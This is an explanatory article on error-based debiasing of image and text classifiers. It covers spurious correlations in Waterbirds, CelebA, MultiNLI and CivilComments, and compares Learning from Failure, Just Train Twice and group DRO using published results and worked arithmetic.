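# Debiasing from misclassified examples, and the assumption that errors reflect a single bias

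## Biased training data and the idea of learning from errors

Error-based debiasing is a family of methods for training classifiers, the machine-learning models that sort inputs into categories. A classifier learns from examples paired with the correct answer, called the label, and it will use any pattern that helps it predict the label. Some of these patterns have nothing to do with the task. If most training photographs of camels show a desert, a model can identify most of them by recognising sand, but it will then fail on a camel in a field. Error-based methods try to correct this without requiring anyone to identify the misleading pattern. They train one model, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and give those examples more weight in another round of training.

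The literature has no settled vocabulary for the problem. Delzer and Bender (2026) complain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that separate research communities pursue the same goal under different names and seldom cite each other. Here a *bias attribute* is a feature that correlates with the correct label in the training data but is not what the task is about, such as the desert behind the camel. A *bias* is a model's reliance on such a feature. A dataset may contain a bias attribute that a given model never uses, in which case the model does not have that bias.

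### Waterbirds and CelebA

The usual test case is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built for the purpose. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, mallards, pelicans and the like) from landbirds. In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, which gives the counts that Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, list:

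| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Does the background point to the right label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | Yes |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | Yes |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | No |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | No |

A model that ignored the bird and looked only at the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 images (95%) correctly and the other 240 incorrectly. Average accuracy hardly reflects this failure, since waterbirds on land are so few that misclassifying all of them would lower it by only 1.2 percentage points.

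Real models land somewhere between the background rule and the intended one. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, in the ordinary way and measured 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst of the four groups. (Their test set has more even backgrounds, so they weighted the average by each group's share of the training data.)

CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, contains a bias that was not deliberately constructed. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the bias attribute is gender. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) reports that 24% of the women are blond, compared with only 2% of the men. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. On this dataset, the same kind of network scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group.

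Those results date from 2019, but the gap remains. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 45.9% on Waterbirds, with a smaller network, and 43.4% on CelebA. Using a large pretrained model does not remove the problem either. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the features of CLIP, a model pretrained on web images and their captions. On a dataset of car pictures, the classifier scored 81.18% overall and 38.71% on the weakest group.

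### Groups, worst-group error and group DRO

The working definitions come from *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020). An example is *bias-aligned* if a rule that uses only the bias attribute classifies it correctly, and *bias-conflicting* if that rule misclassifies it. In Waterbirds, the 4,555 images whose background matches the bird type are bias-aligned and the remaining 240 are bias-conflicting. These labels do not depend on any trained model's predictions.

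A *group* is the set of all examples that share a label and a value of the bias attribute, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. The corresponding error, for a model $f_\theta$ and a set of groups $G$, is

$$\max_{g \in G} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[f_\theta(x) \neq y] \;\big|\; g\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the prediction for input $x$ differs from the label $y$ and 0 otherwise. Its expectation within each group is that group's error rate, and the maximum is the highest of these rates.

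*Standard training*, which the papers call empirical risk minimisation or ERM, pays no attention to groups. It minimises the average loss over all $n$ training examples, where the loss $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from the label:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta).$$

*Group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation over groups) minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

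$$\max_{g \in G} \; L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss over the training examples in group $g$. In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and scales each update to the model by the weight of the group the example came from. A group of 56 images can then steer training as strongly as a group of 3,498.

A large network trained for long enough classifies nearly every training image correctly, including the rare ones, which is a problem for both group DRO and error-based methods. Sagawa and colleagues measured at least 99.9% training accuracy even on the worst groups. At that point almost no loss is left to reduce in any group, and the model's failures show up only on new images. Group DRO therefore needs strong regularisation, which limits how closely the model can fit its training data, or early stopping. With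 those in place, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, compared with 63.7% and 47.8% for standard training tuned over a comparable range of settings. Its average accuracy was 3.5 points lower on Waterbirds and 2 points lower on CelebA.

### Why group labels are often missing

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. Waterbirds has these labels because the people who made the dataset chose the backgrounds. For other datasets, someone has to add them. Liu and colleagues give the example of a filter for toxic online comments, where annotators would have to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions. Nam and colleagues add that the annotators must already understand the bias. For example, they won't label a mark that a hospital's scanner leaves on its images if nobody has noticed it.

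When the attribute is a fact about a person, the law may also restrict collecting or using it. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act originally restricted lenders' collection of demographic data to prevent intentional discrimination; *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) cites this as an example of how such data go missing. The European Union recently loosened its rules slightly with a new Article 4a of the AI Act, which lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that they may do so only when strictly necessary and must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The amendments were in force by late July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

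Asking people directly does not solve the problem either. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that job applicants may withhold their gender for fear of discrimination. Those who do answer are then an unrepresentative sample.

So there is demand for methods that work without group labels. But *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* argues that problems of algorithmic fairness are largely intractable with neither demographic information nor assumptions. Error-based debiasing relies on an assumption in place of group labels.

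### From errors to bias

The approach began with two methods. Learning from Failure weights examples by how badly a deliberately biased network does on them, and Just Train Twice retrains on the mistakes of an ordinary model that stopped training early. The *identification model* is the model whose errors or losses determine the weights, and the *error set* is the set of training examples it misclassifies. *Upweighting* means giving an example more influence, either by increasing its loss weight or by repeating it.

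The reasoning behind both runs as a chain:

1. The identification model relies on a bias.
2. Its errors are therefore examples that conflict with that bias.
3. Upweighting those examples therefore weakens the final model's reliance on the bias.

On Waterbirds, with an identification model that uses the background and nothing else, the chain holds perfectly. The error set is exactly the 240 bias-conflicting images. Count each of them 19 times, and the land backgrounds now carry 3,498 landbirds and the equivalent of 1,064 waterbirds, while the water backgrounds carry the equivalent of 3,496 landbirds and 1,057 waterbirds. Landbirds make up 77% of the images on either background. The background has stopped carrying any information about the label, and nobody had to say that the background was the trouble. (Much beyond a factor of 19 the correlation turns round, and water starts to indicate a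 landbird.)

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) give the usual reason to think that a real identification model comes close to this in their course textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*: the bias is simpler than the task, so it is the first cue a model learns, or the only cue a model of limited capacity can learn. They also warn that this assumption is sometimes false, and that practitioners have to know how complex the task and the possible biases are before they use these methods. This requirement is a problem for a technique whose main appeal is that it needs no knowledge of the bias.

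*Spawrious* (2023) provides some direct evidence that a bias produces errors of the expected kind. It tested standard models on dog breeds whose usual backgrounds changed between training and testing. The models tended to mistake dachshunds on snow for labradors, whose most common background in training was snow. Every breed had the same number of images, so a shortage of dachshunds cannot explain the mistake. But these were errors on new images, and the bias was known in advance. Error-based debiasing has to infer a bias that nobody has named from training errors, which is much less safe than predicting errors from a known bias.

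### Other causes of an error

A model may get an example wrong because of a second bias. Mertia and colleagues point out that a dataset can have several bias attributes. In their car pictures, both the background and an object near the car correlate with the type of car. An image can agree with one of these correlations and conflict with the other, so calling it "bias-conflicting" is meaningful only if we specify which bias.

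A *rare class* also produces errors. Waterbirds make up 23% of the Waterbirds training set, and fewer than 15% of CelebA images are labeled "blond". When an image is ambiguous, predicting the more common label works well on average, so a model can misclassify a waterbird on water even though the background favors the correct label.

Errors can also come from wrong labels. A sparrow in a forest mislabelled "waterbird" looks just like a bias-conflicting example, and even a model that recognised birds perfectly would be marked wrong on it. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2024) observes that mislabelled and bias-conflicting examples are both minorities that contradict what the model has mainly learned. They need opposite treatment, so for data with both problems, *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (2022) aims to emphasise the bias-conflicting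 examples while discarding the wrong labels or reducing their influence. A method that relies only on whether the model erred will emphasise both.

Some images are *hard examples* because the bird is small, blurred, or of a species that could pass for either kind. The model misclassifies them even though the label is right and the background may be helpful.

Last, the errors may come from a *class the model has not yet learned*. A fully trained network makes almost no training errors, so an error-based method has to stop training early or restrict the model in some other way. Suppose the model still classifies every bird as a landbird. It then gets all 1,113 waterbirds wrong, and 1,057 of them are on water, where the background agrees with the label. Upweighting these errors leaves 95% of waterbirds on water, so the background is as good a clue to a waterbird as before.

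Published results suggest that this can happen in practice. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped standard training on Waterbirds after a single pass through the data, training accuracy was 7.1% on the worst group and 86.2% on average, which means about 660 errors. The training set has only 240 bias-conflicting images, so at least 420 of the errors, nearly two thirds, were on bias-aligned ones. Sagawa and colleagues were not trying to build an error set, and a model with more training would make far fewer of these mistakes. But with 19 bias-aligned images for every bias-conflicting one, even a low error rate on the bias-aligned images can produce more errors than a high error rate on the bias-conflicting ones. Jung and colleagues warn that a method that mistakes bias-aligned examples for bias-conflicting ones may amplify the bias it was meant to remove.

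### The single-bias assumption and two separate questions

The *single-bias assumption* is that the identification model's errors are mostly examples that conflict with one bias. This is a stronger claim than that the model is biased, because a model can rely heavily on the background while its errors consist largely of examples from rare classes and mislabeled examples.

The method can help even when the assumption is false. Suppose an identification model misclassifies 60% of the bias-conflicting images in Waterbirds and 5% of the bias-aligned ones. Its error set then has about 144 bias-conflicting images and 228 bias-aligned ones, so most of the errors have nothing to do with the bias and the assumption is false. Yet if each error counts 20 times in training, bias-conflicting images go from 5% of the training weight to 25%, which would probably improve accuracy a good deal on the groups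 the model does poorly on.

A debiasing method can therefore improve accuracy on the weak groups without having identified what the model relies on. Papers on debiasing mostly report worst-group accuracy, which measures the improvement but does not establish that the method found the cause of the errors.

In one experiment, group DRO kept most of its improvement in worst-group accuracy even when the bias was described incorrectly. Sagawa and colleagues withheld the gender labels in CelebA and instead supplied a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, together with four distractors such as eyeglasses and smiling. Worst-group accuracy over the original hair-and-gender groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct attribute and 37.8% with standard training. Lipstick is a fair stand-in for gender, so the method still had indirect information about it, but the description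 of the bias was technically wrong, and the score alone would not have revealed the mistake.

To check what the error set identifies, one has to compare it with labels for the attribute. This is possible on Waterbirds and CelebA because both datasets include those labels. They are usually missing in the settings that error-based methods are meant for, where worst-group accuracy can't be computed without them either.

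## Learning from Failure: weighting examples by a deliberately biased network

Learning from Failure trains two neural networks at once on the same data. The first, the biased network, has a loss function that encourages it to rely on whatever it learns most easily. The second is the classifier the user wants, and it trains mostly on the examples that the biased network handles badly. Nam and colleagues based the method on two observations about ordinary training, which concern which biases do harm and when a network learns them.

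### Harmful and harmless biases

Both observations come from datasets with an artificial bias. Colored MNIST starts from 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Nam and colleagues drew ten colours at random and paired each with one digit. In the version with 99% bias-aligned data, 99% of the zeros have the colour paired with zero, and the rest have one of the other nine. A network can learn to identify the digit from its shape or from its colour.

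Corrupted CIFAR-10 works the same way, with 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object. Each kind is paired with one type of image damage, such as fog, frost or JPEG compression. A second version uses mostly noise and blur.

The same images also support the opposite task. A network can learn to name the colour, in which case the digit becomes the bias attribute, and the correlation is just as strong as before. Nam and colleagues trained networks on both tasks and tested them on images where every combination of the two attributes was equally common:

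| Dataset | Task | Bias attribute | Accuracy after biased training data | Accuracy after unbiased training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100.0% |
| Colored MNIST | Digit | Colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | Corruption | Object | 98.34% | 99.62% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | Object | Corruption | 22.72% | 80.00% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | Corruption | Object | 98.64% | 99.80% |
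| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | Object | Corruption | 21.07% | 79.65% |

The networks that classified colours did not rely on the digits, although the digit alone would have given the right answer on 99% of the training images. The networks that classified digits lost nearly half their accuracy. Nam and colleagues call a bias "malignant" if it lowers accuracy on unbiased data and "benign" if it does not. They explain the difference by arguing that a network relies on whichever attribute is easier to learn, so a bias lowers accuracy only when it is easier to learn than the task.

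However, they inferred "easier" from these same results and did not measure it separately. The closest they came was an experiment that varied the severity of the image damage. Ordinary accuracy on objects fell from 35.37% at the mildest of four levels to 22.72% at the most severe, which fits the explanation. But heavy damage also makes the object harder to see, so the experiment changed the difficulty of both the task and the bias. When they adjusted how much each colour's shade could vary on Colored MNIST, ordinary accuracy hardly changed (50.97% and 50.34% at the two extremes).

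Nam and colleagues found that when the bias was harmful, the loss on bias-aligned examples dropped quickly to almost zero. The loss on bias-conflicting examples rose at first, and began to fall only after the network had nearly finished learning the aligned ones. When the bias was harmless, the two curves were almost indistinguishable. The paper compares this with earlier findings on wrong labels, where networks learned the patterns common to many examples before they memorised the randomly labelled ones. The comparison makes the timing less surprising, and it also means that mislabelled examples and bias-conflicting ones show much the same pattern of loss.

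### Training the biased network

The method exploits this early stage of training. At each step it draws a batch of examples and does three things:

1. It updates the biased network, $f_B$, with a loss called generalised cross-entropy.
2. It computes a weight for each example from the losses of the two networks.
3. It updates the debiased network, $f_D$, with ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by that weight.

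Ordinary cross-entropy is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that a network gives to the correct label. Generalised cross-entropy replaces it with

$$\mathrm{GCE} = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1.$$

As $q$ approaches 0 this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, and at $q = 1$ it is simply $1 - p$. To see what it does in between, differentiate with respect to $p$. The result is $-p^{q-1}$, which is $p^q$ times $-1/p$, the derivative of $-\log p$. The gradient with respect to the network's parameters $\theta$ is therefore

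$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{GCE}}{\partial \theta} = p^q \, \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CE}}{\partial \theta}.$$

With $q = 0.7$, the value Nam and colleagues used throughout, an example at $p = 0.99$ keeps 99% of the influence it would have under cross-entropy. An example at $p = 0.05$ keeps 12%, and one at $p = 0.001$ keeps less than 1%. Once the network has begun to predict digits from their colour, a seven in a colour that sevens don't usually have gets a low $p$ and loses most of the influence that would correct the mistake.

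Nam and colleagues say the generalised loss emphasises easy examples, which is true only in comparison with cross-entropy. If $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label, an example pushes up the score for that label with strength $1 - p$ under cross-entropy and $p^q(1 - p)$ under the generalised loss. At $q = 0.7$, the push is strongest when $p$ is about 0.41. So the biased network learns most from examples it has partly learned, and almost nothing from those where $p$ is near zero.

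*Learning from Failure* took this loss from *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018), which proposed it for training on data with labelling mistakes. Cross-entropy gives the most weight to examples whose labels disagree with the network's predictions. This helps when the labels are right, but leads the network to memorise wrong ones. The loss at $q = 1$ resists wrong labels better but trains very slowly. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, it never passed 38.29% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, while cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven. The generalised loss is a compromise between the two.

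Nam and colleagues took $q = 0.7$ from Zhang and Sabuncu's paper, and *EMO-Debias* (2025), a comparison of methods for reducing gender bias in speech emotion recognition, still uses that value. Zhang and Sabuncu's final model was a network that ignores examples which contradict the majority pattern, but Learning from Failure uses such a network only to identify the examples it ignores.

### Weighting the examples

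The weight compares the ordinary cross-entropy losses of the two networks on the same example:

$$W = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_B}{\mathrm{CE}_B + \mathrm{CE}_D}.$$

For a digit in its usual colour, the biased network might give the correct label a probability of 0.99 and the debiased network might give it 0.70. The losses are then 0.010 and 0.357, so $W$ is $0.010 / 0.367$, or about 0.03. For a digit in an unusual colour, the probabilities might be 0.05 and 0.30. The losses are then 2.996 and 1.204, and $W$ is about 0.71. The unusually coloured digit therefore has about 26 times the weight of the ordinary one in the next update to the debiased network.

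Learning from Failure gives each example a continuous weight that changes as both networks learn, so there is no error set and no cut-off between right and wrong. The weighting has no setting to tune. For stability, Nam and colleagues computed the weights from a moving average of each example's losses. As an alternative to weighting, they tried using the biased network's output to mask the debiased network's predictions during training. On Colored MNIST with 99% bias-aligned data, this reached 52.41%, hardly better than ordinary training.

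The formula contains no term for colour or any other attribute. Suppose both networks give an image's label a probability of 0.05 because the digit is a scrawl. The weight is then 0.5, somewhat lower than for the oddly coloured digit. But the debiased network fits the scrawl less well, which nearly offsets the lower weight. The push on the score for the correct label is 0.48 for the scrawl and 0.50 for the oddly coloured digit. Dividing by the sum of the losses therefore gives little protection against examples that are hard for reasons unrelated to the bias.

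### Results on artificial biases

Nam and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training and with group DRO, which had the true bias labels. Accuracy is on test images with no correlation between the attributes:

| Share of bias-aligned training data | Dataset | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Colored MNIST | 77.63% | 85.39% | 84.50% |
| 98% | Colored MNIST | 62.29% | 80.48% | 76.30% |
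| 99% | Colored MNIST | 50.34% | 74.01% | 71.33% |
| 99.5% | Colored MNIST | 35.34% | 63.39% | 59.67% |
| 95% | Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | 45.24% | 59.95% | 53.15% |
| 98% | Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | 30.21% | 49.43% | 40.19% |
| 99% | Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | 22.72% | 41.37% | 32.11% |
| 99.5% | Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | 17.93% | 31.66% | 29.26% |

When 99.5% of the data is bias-aligned, only about 300 of the 60,000 digits have an unusual colour, yet the method still raised accuracy by 28 points. It beat group DRO in every row without using bias labels. But with 99% bias-aligned data, it recovered only about half of the accuracy lost to the bias on Colored MNIST and about a third on Corrupted CIFAR-10.

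The improvement depended on the first network's special loss. When Nam and colleagues trained that network with ordinary cross-entropy and changed nothing else, accuracy on Colored MNIST at 99% was 49.90%, no better than the 50.34% of ordinary training and far below the full method's 74.01%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the same change reduced the gain over ordinary training from nearly nineteen points to about two.

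The learning curves suggest why. A network trained with cross-entropy got about half of the oddly coloured digits right, so it had learned something about shape as well as colour. The network trained with the generalised loss did little better on them than random guessing. If the biased network learns much the same things as the network being debiased, their losses are similar, the weights all move towards one half, and weighted training reverts to ordinary training.

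### Results on photographs

On CelebA, Nam and colleagues used gender as the bias attribute for two tasks:

| Task | Test groups | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | All four, averaged | 70.25% | 84.24% | 85.43% |
| Blond hair | Bias-conflicting | 52.52% | 81.24% | 83.40% |
| Heavy make-up | All four, averaged | 62.00% | 66.20% | 64.88% |
| Heavy make-up | Bias-conflicting | 33.75% | 45.48% | 50.24% |

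For hair colour, the method came within about two points of group DRO. These accuracies are averaged over groups, so they are not comparable with worst-group accuracies. The method helped much less with make-up, where accuracy on the bias-conflicting groups stayed below 50%, the level expected from random guessing between two answers.

Nam and colleagues also built BAR (biased action recognition), a dataset of photographs of six actions, each with a usual setting: climbing on a rock wall, diving underwater, fishing at the water's surface, racing on a paved track, throwing on a playing field, and pole vaulting against the sky. Crowdworkers sorted the photographs so that the 1,941 training images show the usual settings and the 654 test images do not. Average accuracy rose from 51.85% with ordinary training to 62.98% with Learning from Failure, and accuracy improved for every action. The increase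 was largest for climbing, where results from ordinary training varied widely between runs.

The method's 11-point gain on BAR is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind it. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) point out in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* that the original BAR training set has no bias-conflicting images. If the crowdworkers sorted the images correctly, there were none to upweight, so upweighting them cannot explain the gain. Nam and colleagues suggest that the method made the network train on relatively hard examples. That may well be right, but then accuracy on unusual settings can rise even when the method has found nothing that contradicts the bias.

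The gain may also be fragile. Lee and colleagues rebuilt BAR with a few bias-conflicting images in the training set, which should have suited Learning from Failure better, but the method performed about the same as ordinary training. With 14 such images beside 1,761 aligned ones, Learning from Failure scored 70.16% and ordinary training 70.55%. With 85, the scores were 82.95% and 82.53%. This is not an exact replication, because their ordinary network was much stronger than the original one.

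### Keeping the first network biased

Later work focused on the biased network because the quality of the weights depends on it. Lee and colleagues compared a network trained with generalised cross-entropy to one trained directly on bias labels. The network trained with generalised cross-entropy was less biased. It learned to classify some of the bias-conflicting examples correctly, which lowered their weights.

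They then tested what would happen if the first network never saw most of those examples. Using the true labels, they removed bias-conflicting examples from its training data only; the debiased network still trained on everything. The first network used ordinary cross-entropy here, the choice that had failed in the earlier ablation:

| Aligned examples kept | Conflicting examples kept | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats |
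|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 58.48% | 62.10% | 53.10% |
| 100% | 60% | 73.87% | 73.96% | 71.00% |
| 100% | 20% | 81.58% | 79.36% | 79.22% |
| 60% | 20% | 75.75% | 75.88% | 63.86% |
| 20% | 20% | 63.21% | 69.12% | 60.78% |

BFFHQ is a set of face photographs in which most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men. The task is to tell young from old. In Dogs & Cats, the bias attribute is the animal's colour. On all three datasets, removing four fifths of the conflicting examples improved accuracy by 17 to 26 points. An ordinary loss is evidently good enough if the first network can learn little from the data except the bias. Removing aligned examples as well undid much of the benefit, because the network needs plenty of them to learn the bias.

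In practice nobody has the labels to do this, so Lee and colleagues proposed BiasEnsemble. It trains five networks briefly with the generalised loss and keeps an example for Learning from Failure's first network only if at least three of the five give the correct label a probability of at least 0.99. When 1% of the data was bias-conflicting, adding this step to Learning from Failure raised accuracy from 76.81% to 81.17% on Colored MNIST, from 69.24% to 75.08% on BFFHQ, and from 71.72% to 81.52% on Dogs & Cats.

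Lee and colleagues also report what fraction of each kind of example survived the filter. Combined with the sizes of the training sets, those fractions show what the five networks threw out:

| Dataset | Aligned examples discarded | Conflicting examples discarded | Conflicting share of all discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | about 22 of 54,509 | about 484 of 491 | 96% |
| BFFHQ | about 1,480 of 19,008 | about 145 of 192 | 9% |
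| Dogs & Cats | about 916 of 8,037 | about 72 of 80 | 7% |
| BAR (rebuilt) | about 28 of 1,761 | about 7 of 14 | 19% |

The examples that were difficult for the biased networks were almost exactly the bias-conflicting ones on Colored MNIST, but on photographs most of them were bias-aligned. These are not error sets, because the threshold is strict and the networks surely classified many of the discarded images correctly with a little less confidence. The imbalance also doesn't hurt BiasEnsemble much, since it only needs the remaining data to be more biased than before. But it is a reason not to treat Colored MNIST as typical, because an unusual colour is almost the only thing that makes a digit difficult in that dataset, while a photograph of a face can be difficult in many ways.

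The bias was also less uniform in the photographs. Lee and colleagues mapped which parts of a face affected the predictions of networks that differed only in their random starting values. One network depended mainly on the area around the mouth and another on the eyes and eyebrows. The networks had picked up different visible signs of gender, although the dataset records it in a single column.

Hu, Tu and Sang (2023) found a related problem in *Echoes*. They tracked first networks over 30 passes through the data, some trained with cross-entropy and some with the generalised loss. For both, the error rate on bias-conflicting training examples kept falling until the networks' errors barely distinguished them from the aligned ones. Stopping early doesn't fully solve this, because the right moment is hard to choose without bias labels, and in the first few passes the networks still make mistakes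 on the far more numerous aligned examples.

The Echoes method gradually gives the first network's mistakes less influence on its training. After each pass, it halves the weight of every example that the network got wrong. The debiased network uses the inverse of these weights, so an example that the first network got wrong five times has a weight of 1/32 in the first network and 32 in the debiased one, before a final adjustment that gives each class the same total weight.

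Echoes does not halve any weights in a class whose error rate is above a threshold (50% for the face datasets). Hu and colleagues reason that a high error rate means the network has not yet learned the class, so its errors there do not indicate a conflict with the bias. Under this rule, waterbirds would not gain weight while the model still calls every bird a landbird. But the rule applies to whole classes, so it cannot help when the network knows a class but has not learned a rare species or an unusual pose within it.

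On BFFHQ with 1% bias-conflicting data, Echoes had a worst-group accuracy of 52.0%, versus 40.4% for ordinary training, but its average accuracy was lower, at 70.9% versus 74.4%. When both gender and age were bias attributes in CelebA, Echoes beat Learning from Failure on the worst group by more than 20 points on each of three tasks. Learning from Failure ranged from slightly worse than ordinary training to about five points better.

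Researchers have continued to look for a more reliably biased network. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) argues that networks are likely to memorise the few bias-conflicting examples within very few passes over the training data, after which the basic assumption of these methods no longer holds. It therefore amplifies the bias with synthetic data.

### Assessing the method without knowing the bias

Published results for Learning from Failure on BFFHQ conflict. With 1% bias-conflicting data, Lee and colleagues found that it achieved 69.24% accuracy on bias-conflicting images as a whole, compared with 60.96% for ordinary training. Hu and colleagues found that it did worse than ordinary training on the worst single group, with 30.0% accuracy compared with 40.4%. Lee and colleagues also reported the best test accuracy that each run reached at any point, while Hu and colleagues reported the accuracy at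 the end of training, arguing that someone with no knowledge of the bias has no way to pick a better moment. Hu and colleagues' choice is closer to the situation the method is meant for.

Nam and colleagues argue that users of the method need only a "yes/no type of knowledge", namely whether a network learns the bias in their data before it learns the task. The data must also include some bias-conflicting examples. The researchers could answer yes for their own datasets because they knew the bias attribute and could plot the losses of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples separately, but a user who does not know what the bias is cannot make that plot.

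Nam and colleagues come close to conceding this in their broader impact statement, where they acknowledge that assessing how far the method reduces risk "can be a challenge without specifically identifying the biases". They hope that the examples that are hard for a model to learn will help people discover unnoticed biases, but someone would have to look through those examples and work out what they have in common. That would be hard on BFFHQ, where about nine in ten of the images that BiasEnsemble discarded were bias-aligned.

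## Just Train Twice: retraining on the first model's mistakes

Just Train Twice, which Liu and colleagues published a year after Learning from Failure, needs only two ordinary training runs, rather than the earlier method's special loss and two networks trained side by side. The first run produces a list of the training examples that the model misclassified, and the second trains a new model with more weight on those examples.

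### The procedure

1. Train an identification model by standard training for $T$ epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data).
2. Run it on the training set and collect every example it misclassifies. This is the error set, $E$.
3. Build a new training set in which each example in $E$ appears $\lambda$ times and every other example appears once.
4. Train a new model on that set, again by standard training.

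The second model therefore minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in E} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta) \;+\; \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \notin E} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta).$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is standard training. Every misclassified example gets the same weight, whether the first model was narrowly or confidently wrong, and the error set stays fixed throughout the second run.

The first model has to stop training before it fits nearly all its data, or the error set would be almost empty and the second run would repeat the first. Regularisation also makes the first model fit the data more slowly. On Waterbirds, both models used a penalty on large parameter values 10,000 times stronger than the best setting for standard training, and a learning rate 100 times lower.

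These restraints probably explain why an ordinary loss works here, even though Learning from Failure performed badly with one on Colored MNIST. In that method, the first network keeps training alongside the second, so it has time to learn both the bias and the task.

Liu and colleagues chose $T$ and $\lambda$ separately for each dataset:

| Dataset | Epochs for the first model ($T$) | Copies of each error ($\lambda$) |
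|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 100 |
| CelebA | 1 | 50 |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 6 |
| CivilComments | 2 | 6 |

The values of $T$ differ less than they seem to, because Waterbirds is much smaller than CelebA. Sixty epochs on Waterbirds cover about 288,000 images, and one epoch on CelebA covers about 163,000.

The value of $\lambda$ for Waterbirds is harder to explain by the reasoning behind the method. If the error set held exactly the 240 bias-conflicting images, about 19 copies of each would balance the backgrounds. With a hundred copies, the training set would contain the equivalent of 18,400 landbirds on water and only 1,057 waterbirds on water, so water would become a strong sign of a landbird. The real error set also contains many bias-aligned images, and Liu and colleagues found $\lambda$ by trial.

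### Two language datasets

Alongside Waterbirds and CelebA, Liu and colleagues used two text datasets, on which they trained BERT, a pretrained language model.

*MultiNLI* contains pairs of sentences. The model has to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). The bias attribute is whether the second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing". Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, list the training pairs in each group:

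| Label | No negation word | Negation word |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 |
| Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 |

Of the pairs with a negation word, 76% are contradictions, compared with 30% of those without one. But only 7% of all pairs contain a negation word, so a model that relied on negation alone would have almost no information about the other 93%, whereas every Waterbirds image has a background.

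*CivilComments* contains 269,038 training comments from online forums, of which 11% are toxic, and the task is to detect the toxic ones. The bias attributes are mentions of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black and White. Among comments that mention any of them, 16.4% are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest, so a model can learn to treat a mention as evidence of toxicity.

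Eight identities and two labels make 16 groups, and these overlap. A comment about a Muslim woman belongs to two of them, and a comment that mentions no identity belongs to none. Standard group DRO can't handle overlapping groups, so Liu and colleagues gave it four groups instead, defined by whether the comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, still uses the original 16 groups.

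### Results

| Dataset | Measure | Standard training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Average | 97.3% | 91.2% | 93.3% | 93.5% |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 72.6% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Average | 95.6% | 85.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 47.2% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | Average | 82.4% | 80.8% | 78.6% | 81.4% |
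| MultiNLI | Worst group | 67.9% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | Average | 92.6% | 92.5% | 91.1% | 88.9% |
| CivilComments | Worst group | 57.4% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

Just Train Twice beat Learning from Failure on the worst group of every dataset. Its average accuracy was 1.5 to 7.6 points lower than that of standard training.

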